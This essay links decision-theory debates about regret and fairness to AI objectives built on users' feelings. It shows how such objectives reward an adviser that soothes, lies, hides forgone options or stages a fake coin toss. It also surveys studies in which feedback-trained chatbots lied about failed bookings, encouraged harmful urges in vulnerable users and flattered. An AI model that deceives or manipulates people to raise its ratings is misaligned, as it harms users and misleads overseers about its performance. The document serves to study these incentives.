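# Replacing felt regret and perceived fairness with objective stand-ins in AI objectives

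## Why feelings get written into objectives

An AI system that chooses on someone's behalf has an objective, the quantity that its designers built or trained it to maximise. The objective scores outcomes, and an outcome is whatever results from an option, described in as much detail as the objective takes into account. For a system that manages savings, an outcome might be only a sum of money. Most people also care about avoiding regret and unfair treatment, and a system that ignores this will make choices they reject. Designers therefore have a reason to write felt attributes into the objective, meaning features of an outcome that consist in someone's state of mind, such as felt regret or perceived fairness.

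A system that scores higher when its user feels less regret can raise its score by changing the feeling without improving the user's circumstances. One kind of repair replaces the feeling with a stand-in, a fact about the world that does not depend on anyone's current feelings, such as whether good reasons supported the decision, what the rejected option would have yielded, or who received what. Another judges results by the preferences the user had before the system began to influence them. How much is lost by replacing a feeling with a fact depends on whether people cared about the feeling itself or the fact behind it. Decision theorists faced that question while defending a theory of rational choice against two counterexamples.

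### Expected utility and a pair of gambles

In expected utility theory, a utility function u gives every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the person likes better. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, and a rational person picks an option with the highest total. If the first thousand dollars matters more to someone than the fourth, a sure sum can have a higher expected utility than a gamble with a higher average payout. Economists usually model risk aversion this way.

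In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern tied the expected utility rule to a short list of conditions on preferences. The contested one is the independence axiom, which says that a possibility two options share should not affect the choice between them. Mongin's *The Allais paradox* states it formally. A person who prefers lottery p to lottery q must also prefer "p with probability α, otherwise r" to "q with probability α, otherwise r", whatever the third lottery r is, and the reverse must also hold. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's defence of a closely related condition. He argued that a coin never lands both heads and tails, so what would happen on tails should not "contaminate" a comparison of what happens on heads.

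Now take Ana, who can have 3,000 for certain or a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. She takes the sure sum. Then she faces a second choice, between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.2 chance of 4,000. The chances look nearly equal, so she goes for the bigger prize. Both decisions seem sensible, and many people make both. Yet no utility function of money alone fits them. The first choice requires

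u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000) + 0.2 × u(0).

The second requires

0.2 × u(4,000) + 0.8 × u(0) > 0.25 × u(3,000) + 0.75 × u(0).

Multiplying the second line by four and subtracting 3 × u(0) from each side gives 0.8 × u(4,000) + 0.2 × u(0) > u(3,000), the opposite of the first line. The declining value of money does not resolve this contradiction, because the argument assumes nothing about the shape of u.

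Ana has broken the independence axiom. Each option in the second pair gives her a 0.25 chance of getting the matching option from the first pair and a 0.75 chance of getting nothing (a quarter of 0.8 is 0.2). Since the added chance of nothing is the same for both options, under the axiom it should not affect her choice.

This is a simpler version of the choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952, which had prizes of 100 and 500 million francs. Later researchers mostly treated the Allais paradox as evidence that real people deviate from the theory. But Mongin argues in his history of the 1952 Paris conference on risk that Allais was writing about "the rational man", and thought a very prudent person could make both choices with good reason. If Allais was right, we can't dismiss Ana's choices as confused.

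### One treat, two children

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different difficulty in 1967, which Machina (1989) turned into a family example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, whom Wolfgang Schwarz calls Abbie and Ben in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it outright to either child.

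If the outcomes are just "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the coin toss is worth ½ × u(Abbie) + ½ × u(Ben), an average that cannot exceed both utilities. So expected utility cannot represent the mother's preference for the toss over either outcome, however strongly or weakly she favours one child. Bradley and Stefánsson apply the same proof to a hospital with a single kidney and two equally needy patients, where preferring a lottery looks even less like a quirk. According to the textbook's discussion of the mother, it would be absurd to deny rational people a concern for fairness.

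### Putting regret and unfairness into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes were badly described. If Ana ends up with nothing, they argue, she is worse off after turning down a sure 3,000 than after losing on a long shot, and a table that lists only money omits this difference. Redescription means adding features such as regret or unfairness to the description of outcomes so that a preference fits expected utility theory again.

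Suppose Ana values nothing at 0 points, 3,000 at 78 and 4,000 at 100. If she considers only the money, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 80 points, so she prefers it to a sure 3,000. Now suppose that if she refuses the sure sum and loses, regret takes away another 20 points. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) = 76, and she takes the sure 3,000. The second pair has no sure sum, so the deduction doesn't apply, and she prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, worth 20 points, to a 25% chance of 3,000, worth 19.5. Similarly, the mother prefers a fair toss if a treat is worth 10 points when the toss decides which child gets it and 7 when she decides.

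Bradley and Stefánsson describe regret as a bad feeling that comes with knowing one could have acted differently and that things would then have gone better. The 20-point deduction could be for the feeling, or for the fact the person knows, which is that they could have acted differently and got a better result.

Schwarz's textbook uses a variation on the Allais paradox to separate feeling frustrated from disliking avoidable risk. Suppose that someone draws the ball after your death, and the money goes to your children, who never learn how it came about. Nobody would feel frustrated by a loss, but you might still want to avoid the gamble because you dislike leaving things to chance unnecessarily. The textbook describes the bad outcome as "£0 and incurred avoidable risk", and whether that description is true doesn't depend on what anyone feels.

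Fairness can likewise refer to a feeling or a fact. The mother may want to spare the losing child a sense of grievance, or she may want each child to have had a chance. If she chooses Ben in advance and then fakes the coin toss, both children may go away satisfied, though Abbie never had a chance. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson take the factual view, treating a preference for the coin toss as a preference for equal objective chances. They suggest that chances have diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If certainty of the treat is worth 1 to a child and an even chance is worth 0.6, giving the treat to one child outright yields a total of 1, while a fair toss yields 1.2. A theorist can include these chances in the outcomes or drop the principle that options with equally good results in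 every case are equally good, and Bradley and Stefánsson leave that choice open.

The factual reading also solves the old puzzle of why the mother shouldn't toss again once the coin has come up heads for Abbie, if a toss was better than a gift before it landed. A policy of tossing again after heads would have given Abbie a one-quarter chance and Ben three quarters, instead of the equal chances that a single toss gave them. In the kidney case, the patient who lost the lottery is dead and feels nothing, yet most people still think it matters that a fair lottery took place.

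The two readings often work equally well for predicting what Ana or the mother will choose, because the same deduction goes in the same cell. They lead to different results when someone can change the feeling without changing the fact.

### Is redescription too easy?

A method that can justify any preference looks suspicious, and Ana could explain any pattern of choices by adding a taste for exactly that pattern. The philosopher John Broome therefore proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, getting nothing after refusing a sure thing counts as a different outcome from getting nothing when no sure thing was offered, because a person can reasonably care about having refused it. The day of the week presumably isn't a good enough reason to treat two outcomes as different.

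Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find the rule's use of "rational" unclear. It could mean that the preference coheres with the person's other attitudes, or that it is for something the person is justified in caring about, and the two tests can give different answers. They also discuss James Dreier's objection that a good reason for a choice may not be the reason that moved the person, who might really have been inconsistent. A rival rule is therefore based on the preferences the person actually has. Applying it requires finding out how Ana divides up her outcomes, and her saying "I would have regretted it" does not settle that. A third rule, based on the properties the person desires, seems to them to reduce to the second.

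Whichever rule one picks, one must still decide whether the objective should refer to feelings or to facts. People can reasonably want to avoid unpleasant feelings as well as needless risks and unfair procedures.

Baccelli and Mongin mainly object that redescriptions are logically *trivial*, *incomplete* and *insular*. They are trivial because once the two zeros carry different labels, the axiom no longer applies to Ana's pair of choices, so it is not violated, but it also explains nothing about them. To explain them, the axiom would have to require her second choice given her first. Redescriptions are incomplete because they record regret only in the one cell where it is needed, though someone who took the sure sum might equally regret missing the 4,000. They are insular because they make no connection to the theories of regret and disappointment that decision theorists have already worked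 out in detail.

In the Allais case, connecting the redescription to those theories leads to a dilemma. The usual theories of regret compare, draw by draw, what a person got with what the other option would have paid. In the filtered form of Ana's second pair, one draw decides whether she gets through the filter and another decides the gamble. If she takes the riskier ticket, she gets through a quarter of the time and then loses a fifth of the time, so in one case out of twenty she ends with nothing when the safer ticket would have paid 3,000. If we subtract 20 points for regret in that case too, the riskier ticket is worth 20 − 1 = 19, against 19.5 for the safer one, so Ana should now play safe in both pairs. These values are exactly a quarter of the earlier 76 and 78, and any regret we added for choosing the safer ticket would also scale by a quarter. Regret of this kind respects the axiom,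 so it cannot produce the pattern it was supposed to explain. Baccelli and Mongin show this for a rule that minimises the largest possible regret and extend the result to subtler rules. They note an exception, the regret theory of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, which recovers the pattern if the two options run on separate, independent draws.

Disappointment reproduces the choices better. It compares a result with what the *same* option could have paid, and David Bell measures it as the shortfall from the option's average. Losing the first gamble leaves Ana 3,200 short. In the second pair, the shortfall is only 800 on the riskier ticket and 750 on the safer one. If the large shortfall takes off 20 points and the small ones take off 1, Ana chooses the sure sum by 78 to 76 and then the riskier ticket by 19.2 to 18.75, which is Allais's pattern. But the value of a result now depends on what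 would have happened on other draws, which the axiom excludes. Baccelli and Mongin combine Bell's measure with a rule based only on each option's worst result. On their own figures, that rule favours the safer lottery in both choices, so the example works only if probabilities are included, as they are here. They conclude that one can keep the axiom or explain the choices, but that no developed theory of these feelings does both.

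The dilemma has most force against one particular fact, the draw-by-draw comparison with the rejected option. Ana's feeling need not match that comparison. After losing a long shot, she may reason that she would most likely have got nothing anyway, and feel little. "Incurred avoidable risk" doesn't match it either, since the second pair contained no safe alternative to refuse. In an earlier paper, *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) approach the first point from the other direction. They ask why, if Ana passes the filter and then loses, this zero should hurt less than the zero in the first pair, since what might have happened at the filter is over. They are surely right about someone who watches the two draws separately. Someone who sees only the final result may feel differently, which suggests that felt regret depends partly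 on how the lottery is presented. They also think that feelings belong in the evaluation of outcomes and not in their description, as when a utility function depends on the chooser's mental state or on the outcome she passed up.

Schwarz's *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* replies to both papers and treats the dispute as largely verbal. Economists use "utility" for a function of material goods, because that restriction lets them derive laws of demand. Philosophers use it for everything a person ultimately cares about. On the philosophers' usage, including Ana's regret doesn't redescribe the outcome, because the outcome was incomplete without it. Schwarz has little interest in the existing theories of regret, since each allows for only a few special concerns. Schwarz also rejects Broome's rule. Suppose someone prefers x to y where reason demands indifference,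 and pays to get x. Broome's rule implies that the choice violates expected utility, but Schwarz places the fault in the odd desire, since the person acts on it perfectly well.

This means that the theory alone rules out no behaviour. The textbook adds that the theory becomes testable once we know something about a person's beliefs and aims, as we do with players at a chess championship, who want to win. It also describes a problem with measuring utilities. Von Neumann's method measures them by asking how people rank lotteries over outcomes. If one outcome is "Abbie gets the treat, and no chance process decided it", a lottery that yields this outcome is a contradiction, so the mother can't be asked to rank one.

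Schwarz's reply seems right as an account of what expected utility means, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to write an objective. A system can't compute "everything Ana cares about," so a designer has to name the feature that triggers the deduction and say how the system will detect it. "Ana feels regret" and "Ana lost after refusing a safe option" then become different instructions.

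### Ana's choice with an AI adviser

Suppose an AI adviser makes a single choice for Ana between 3,000 for certain and a 0.8 chance of 4,000. The draw takes place either way. If the adviser takes the gamble, Ana sees the result, and after a loss she knows she could have had 3,000. If it takes the sure sum, she never learns how the gamble would have gone.

| The adviser's choice | The draw wins (0.8) | The draw loses (0.2) |
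|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | 3,000; she has missed 1,000 and does not know it | 3,000; she has escaped a loss and does not know it |
| Gamble | 4,000 | 0; she knows that she could have had 3,000 |

If the objective is the value of the money minus the regret Ana feels, the earlier numbers give the sure sum a score of 78 and the gamble 76, so the adviser takes the sure sum. The sure sum leads partly because Ana never learns how the gamble would have turned out. In four cases out of five she has missed 1,000, but the objective deducts nothing because she cannot regret what she never hears about. If someone told her the result, and she felt even 3 points of regret at missing the 1,000, the sure sum's score would fall to 78 − 0.8 × 3 = 75.6 and the adviser would take the gamble.

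## How an objective over feelings rewards changing the feelings

So far Ana's adviser has only chosen between the gamble and the sure sum. In practice an adviser also explains results to her, decides what goes into her statements and perhaps asks how satisfied she is. All of this can affect the regret that its objective counts. A simple argument says that the adviser will use these powers to lower her regret:

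1. The adviser's score depends on how Ana feels.
2. The adviser can change how she feels without changing what the feeling is about.
3. Changing the feeling sometimes costs less than improving the facts.
4. The adviser is good at finding whatever raises its score.

If all four premises hold, the adviser will sometimes change the feeling and leave the facts alone. Any of them can fail, though.

### When the argument fails

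If the objective counts only Ana's money, the adviser gains nothing by cheering her up. But an objective that uses satisfaction ratings can reward cheering her up even if no one intended it, because ratings depend partly on mood. Designers can also include feelings on purpose. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) proposes a utility function in which a person's mental state comes between an event and its value.

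The argument also requires that something other than a better result can reduce Ana's regret, and research on regret suggests that it can. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) lists what people do about regret when they can't undo a decision. They look for a silver lining, decide that the other option was never much good, tell themselves that the result was inevitable, or blame whoever advised them. An adviser could suggest most of these thoughts, though presumably not the last. In one experiment the paper describes, people who won a $15 book token felt less regret about missing a $50 liquor store token than about missing a $50 book token. The two missed prizes were worth the same, but the liquor store token was harder to compare with the prize they had won.

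Zeelenberg and Pieters say researchers know very little about how well people's attempts to prevent regret succeed, so we don't know how much an adviser could reduce Ana's regret by talking to her. There is firmer evidence that information changes how people feel about an outcome. In the eye-tracking study *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment*, participants felt very differently about the same 5-euro loss depending on how much they saw the lottery they had rejected would have paid.

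The incentive to change people's feelings also depends on how hard people are to influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system with little power over people may have no reason to change them, because trying would lose more reward than it gained. A designer can discourage influence further by penalizing it heavily. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. That would make influence easier as models grow, but only slowly.

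A system with a longer time horizon can also gain from a change that lowers ratings at first. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates his first exposure to them at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. A system scored on his ratings at the time of each exposure has a total of 0 after two exposures and +100 after three.

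Finally, a system can miss an opportunity to score higher by changing people's feelings. It may have too little data or training, or settle on a strategy that is good enough. Relying on this would be unwise. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study in which conversational agents with hidden objectives could steer people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use.

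### The path test

Designers can check for this problem before they build anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the system's decision, one or more represent its score, and the rest represent the other relevant variables. A system has a control incentive over a variable when changing that variable is a means to a higher score. For a diagram with a single decision, they prove that a control incentive over a variable X is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. An adviser that invests and then talks to Ana acts more than once, but we can treat its choice of a whole plan as one decision.

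In Ana's diagram, the adviser's decision affects how much money she gets, what she knows about the rejected option, and what the adviser says to her. All three affect her felt regret. Money and felt regret each have an arrow into the score. That gives four paths:

- decision → money → score
- decision → money → felt regret → score
- decision → what Ana knows → felt regret → score
- decision → what the adviser says → felt regret → score

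The last two paths don't pass through the money, so the adviser can raise its score along them without changing Ana's finances. The draw that settles the gamble also affects the money, and the adviser would score higher if it could control the draw. Everitt and colleagues call this positive value of control. There is no control incentive on the draw, because no arrow runs to it from the decision.

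The diagram for perceived fairness is similar. Suppose a household assistant gives the treat to Abbie or Ben, and its score depends on how fair the children think the procedure was. The assistant's decision affects both the procedure and what the children see of it. What they see shapes their beliefs, which determine how fair the procedure seems to them, and this affects the score. The actual procedure affects this part of the score only through the children's beliefs.

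Suppose the assistant scores 10 if both children believe a fair toss decided who got the treat and 7 if they don't, plus 1 if Ben gets it, because he makes less mess. An honest toss scores 10.5 on average, while a staged toss that always favours Ben scores 11 if both children believe it was fair. If Abbie notices the trick with probability q, the staged toss scores 11 − 3q on average, which is higher than the honest toss whenever q is less than 1/6.

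In the theorem, a "possible" incentive is one that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would create. The arrows don't show whether the actual numbers create it, or how strong it is. If soothing Ana would lower the objective overall, the system has no incentive to do it, even though the path exists. The designer also has to draw the right arrows, which is difficult when the variables are someone's beliefs and moods.

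Even without such a path, a system may still affect people's feelings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating human text, even if nothing in its objective rewards manipulation. A system can also change people as a side effect. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even completely random recommendations shifted the users' tastes.

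The test can also show how a design change affects an agent's incentives. *MONA* (2025) uses it to analyse agents that optimise one step at a time, with an overseer's approval in place of longer-term planning. Such an agent has a control incentive over the immediate results of its action but none over later states and rewards. If Ana's adviser worked this way, it would have no incentive to take the gamble now to soothe her later. Once she had lost, it could still have an incentive to soothe her if that step's score included her feelings. Designers can also stop changes in feelings from affecting the score, for instance by judging results by the preferences a person had beforehand.

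### What soothing does to the advice

We can put numbers on Ana's diagram by scoring each result as the money she gets minus the regret she feels. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count the money at face value and set her regret after losing the gamble at 3,000, the sum she could have had. This is close to the formula in *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026), which subtracts from a person's money the gap between what she got and the most she thinks another choice would have brought her, weighted by how sensitive she is to regret.

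The gamble pays 3,200 on average and brings 3,000 of regret one time in five, so it scores 3,200 − 600 = 2,600. The sure sum scores 3,000, provided that Ana never hears how the gamble would have gone and doesn't brood about it. (On the formula in *Regret in Games* she would brood a little, because she knows that the gamble averaged 3,200. That takes off 200, and the sure sum still wins.)

Suppose the adviser can talk to Ana after a loss and reduce her regret from 3,000 to 500. The gamble now scores 3,200 − 0.2 × 500 = 3,100, so the adviser takes it. Its ability to soothe Ana has changed its choice, and she now ends up with nothing one time in five, which never happened when it took the sure sum.

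The gamble scores higher than the sure sum once the adviser can get her regret below 1,000. If soothing her has a cost, the remaining regret plus that cost must be below 1,000. An adviser that can reduce her regret to 500 will therefore change its advice if each soothing conversation costs less than 500.

The adviser could also hide what Ana gave up. After a loss, it could report that the investment failed without mentioning that a safe 3,000 had been available. If she never finds out, she can't regret missing it, and the gamble scores the full 3,200.

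| What the adviser does | Average money | Average felt regret | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, and leave Ana's regret alone | 3,200 | 600 | 2,600 |
| Sure sum, and never show her the draw | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Gamble, and soothe her after a loss | 3,200 | 100 | 3,100 |
| Gamble, and hide the sure sum | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |

We can check the soothing plan against the exact definition of a control incentive. If we leave out the option of hiding, the best plan is to gamble and soothe, which scores 3,100. If we keep the money from that plan but put back the regret Ana would have felt without soothing, the score falls to 3,200 − 600 = 2,600. Because replacing only the regret changes the best plan's score, the adviser has a control incentive over regret. If the objective were money alone, the same replacement would leave the score at 3,200, so there would be no such incentive.

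Whether Ana is worse off with the adviser that soothes her depends on whether she minded the bad feeling or the avoidable risk. Comforting her afterwards removes most of the feeling but none of the risk, and the score is 3,100 either way.

As in the earlier calculation, the sure sum loses its lead if Ana always sees how the draw went. It then brings regret of 1,000 four times in five and scores 3,000 − 800 = 2,200, below the gamble's 2,600. Battigalli and colleagues prove more generally that if regret is proportional to the missed amount, the person chooses without knowing the draw, and she sees everything afterwards, the option with the highest average payout always comes out best, as it would without regret.

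### Changing the feeling, the report or the knowledge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a case in which soothing completely succeeds in changing the feeling itself. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's objective is her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by calming her worries about her health than by urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

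An adviser can also change what a client reports without changing what the client feels. No system observes regret directly, so the score comes from a rating, an answer to a question, or some other sign. The diagram therefore needs a node for the report. Felt regret affects the report, which feeds into the score, but the adviser's decision also affects the report directly. Zeelenberg and Pieters observe that people are often reluctant to admit regret, because admitting it looks like admitting failure. An adviser might exploit this by opening a question with a mention of how happy most clients are with their decisions. If Ana feels 3,000 of regret and reports 500, the gamble scores 3,100, the same as if the adviser had comforted her.

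By hiding the sure sum, the adviser changes what Ana knows, and so what she feels. *Regret in Games* shows how valuable this kind of control can be. In one of its models, Bob has an expiring job offer from an agency and asks for more time. If he would later learn whether he could have got a better job elsewhere, and he cares enough about regret, he would turn the offer down without an extension, so the agency has to give him one. If he would never find out, the agency can refuse and he takes the job. The agency prefers the second result, which it gets without improving the offer.

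The same objective can make useful information look harmful. In another of the paper's examples, a bet wins or loses 1, and a free forecast will put the chance of winning at either 0.6 or 0.3, with equal probability. Without the forecast, the chance is 0.45, so the player doesn't bet and scores 0. With it, she would bet only when the chance is 0.6, and would make 0.1 on average. But she would also lose one time in five overall. If each loss brings 0.75 of regret, her average score falls by 0.15 to −0.05, so she scores higher by refusing the forecast.

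*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people score a system without seeing everything it does. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who takes the absence of error messages as a sign of success rates a failed installation more highly when the assistant hides them. Lang and colleagues measure how much better the result looks to the user than it is, and they call it deceptive inflation when a system increases that gap.

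The gap is obvious for the software because the program doesn't work. It is harder to identify for felt regret. If Ana doesn't know about the sure 3,000, she feels no regret about it, so nothing has gone wrong under an objective that counts only money and felt regret. There is a gap only if we count the fact that she passed up the 3,000, which the objective leaves out.

### Comfort and manipulation get the same score

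After a loss, the adviser could truthfully tell Ana that the gamble was a good bet on average and that she hit the one-in-five chance of losing, as a decent human adviser would. It could also tell her, falsely, that the sure offer would have fallen through anyway. If either message brings her regret down to 500, the plan scores 3,100. If the lie brings it down to 400 instead, the plan that includes the lie scores 3,120, so the adviser chooses to lie.

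People often distinguish persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the influence is covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain that people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them, but can't consent to covert influence and may fail to resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* likewise defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. The score doesn't depend on whether Ana knew what the adviser was doing. Both messages follow the same path in the diagram, from what the adviser says to felt regret to the score.

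Withholding information raises the same difficulty. Ana might ask the adviser not to send her news of investments she turned down, and many people would find that sensible. If the adviser leaves out the same news without asking, to keep her regret low, she receives the same statement and the adviser receives the same score. A designer could subtract points for lies and covert influence, if anyone can define them precisely enough, but the objective would still reward the lower regret they produce.

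It is also hard to say how much regret the adviser should aim for. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Regret seems to qualify, because a designer would have to decide how much Ana ought to feel after losing a reasonable gamble, and zero isn't obviously correct. Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that regret helps people notice poor decisions and choose differently next time. In their research on dissatisfied customers, disappointment predicted complaints, while regret predicted switching to another provider. An adviser that talks Ana out of her regret, even truthfully, therefore also makes her less likely to switch to another adviser.

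## What happens when systems are trained on users' approval

Ana's adviser is imaginary, but developers have trained real chatbots on users' approval, and we can look at those to see whether training produces systems that influence people's reactions. None of these chatbots had a term for regret or fairness in its objective, so the evidence about those feelings is indirect. But a thumbs-up, like felt regret, depends on what the person knows and how they heard it, as well as on what happened.

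### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

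Some of the simulated users wanted to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event. The booking tool always failed, but only the model could see the error message, and users tended to give a bad rating when it told them about the failure. After training, the model often claimed the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The false claim works like hiding the sure 3,000 from Ana. Talking users out of booking changes what they want, so they mind the failure less.

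In therapy-style conversations, users described an urge to drink, steal or become violent, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage these urges. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. Other users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time. Williams and colleagues designed these users to enjoy the experience if they went ahead, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

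Before training, the model almost never behaved badly, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Nobody showed it how to lie or flatter, but its replies varied at random and the harmful ones earned higher ratings, so they became common within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way. This supports the premise that a system will find whatever raises its score, since even these fairly small models did so with a simple training method.

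These experiments offer less support for the worry that systems might change people now to collect higher ratings much later. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not noticeably increase.

### When only a few users are vulnerable

Most people who ask for help with drinking presumably don't reward a chatbot for telling them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short profile, and gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the profiles didn't describe anyone as gullible.

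Being rare gives gameable users little protection, because a model that can identify them can encourage them without lowering other users' ratings. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0.1, while gameable users rate them at 0.3 and 1. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone scores only 0.118 on average, while giving everyone good advice scores 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.79. Encouraging only the gameable users raises that slightly, to 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804.

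Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data, which did little to reduce the harm even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores might think the problem had gone away. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which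 could still earn a high rating.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

These experiments used simulated users, so they can't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for feeding an addiction. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which seems right if the claim is only that the incentive could exist in a real product. The incentive's strength would depend on how often such people leave ratings and how easily a model could recognise them, and simulations can't establish either.

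### Training on hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from real users of Meta's AI chatbot. One of these was the Love Reaction, a heart emoji that users add by pressing and holding a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings partly because hearts had the strongest positive correlation with whether new users were still active in their second week.

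They first trained a reward model, which estimates the probability that the latest reply in a conversation will get a heart. Developers can use it to test a new chatbot before release, or as a score to train the chatbot on. It did very well as a test. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Nobody had trained those versions directly to get hearts, so we can't infer from the correlation what happens when someone does.

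Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0 in one, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts |
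|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The smaller rise in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, but the larger one is clear. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often leave one when a conversation ends well. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when there was no reason to end the conversation.

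The reward model correctly predicted that these versions would get more hearts, but a heart had become a less reliable sign of a good conversation. Some of the extra hearts may reflect a real improvement, since people may enjoy a more cheerful chatbot, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. However, helpfulness fell by 16% in the version with the most hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

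*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper by chatbot developers, reports similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave them to clarifying questions. The developers did not train directly on predicted approval and used it only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company completed the release on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

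When training the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. If training has made a model better at winning approval, the model will look like an improvement on a test that measures approval.

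OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to dislike flattery. But long-term satisfaction is still a feeling, and a system can raise it by soothing people, as Alice's assistant did.

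### Accuracy and approval

Training on ratings would be safer if people reliably gave higher ratings to more accurate assistants. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One had instructions to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no special instructions.

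A simulated user kept pushing each version towards a different answer on factual questions. The accurate version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test without this pressure.

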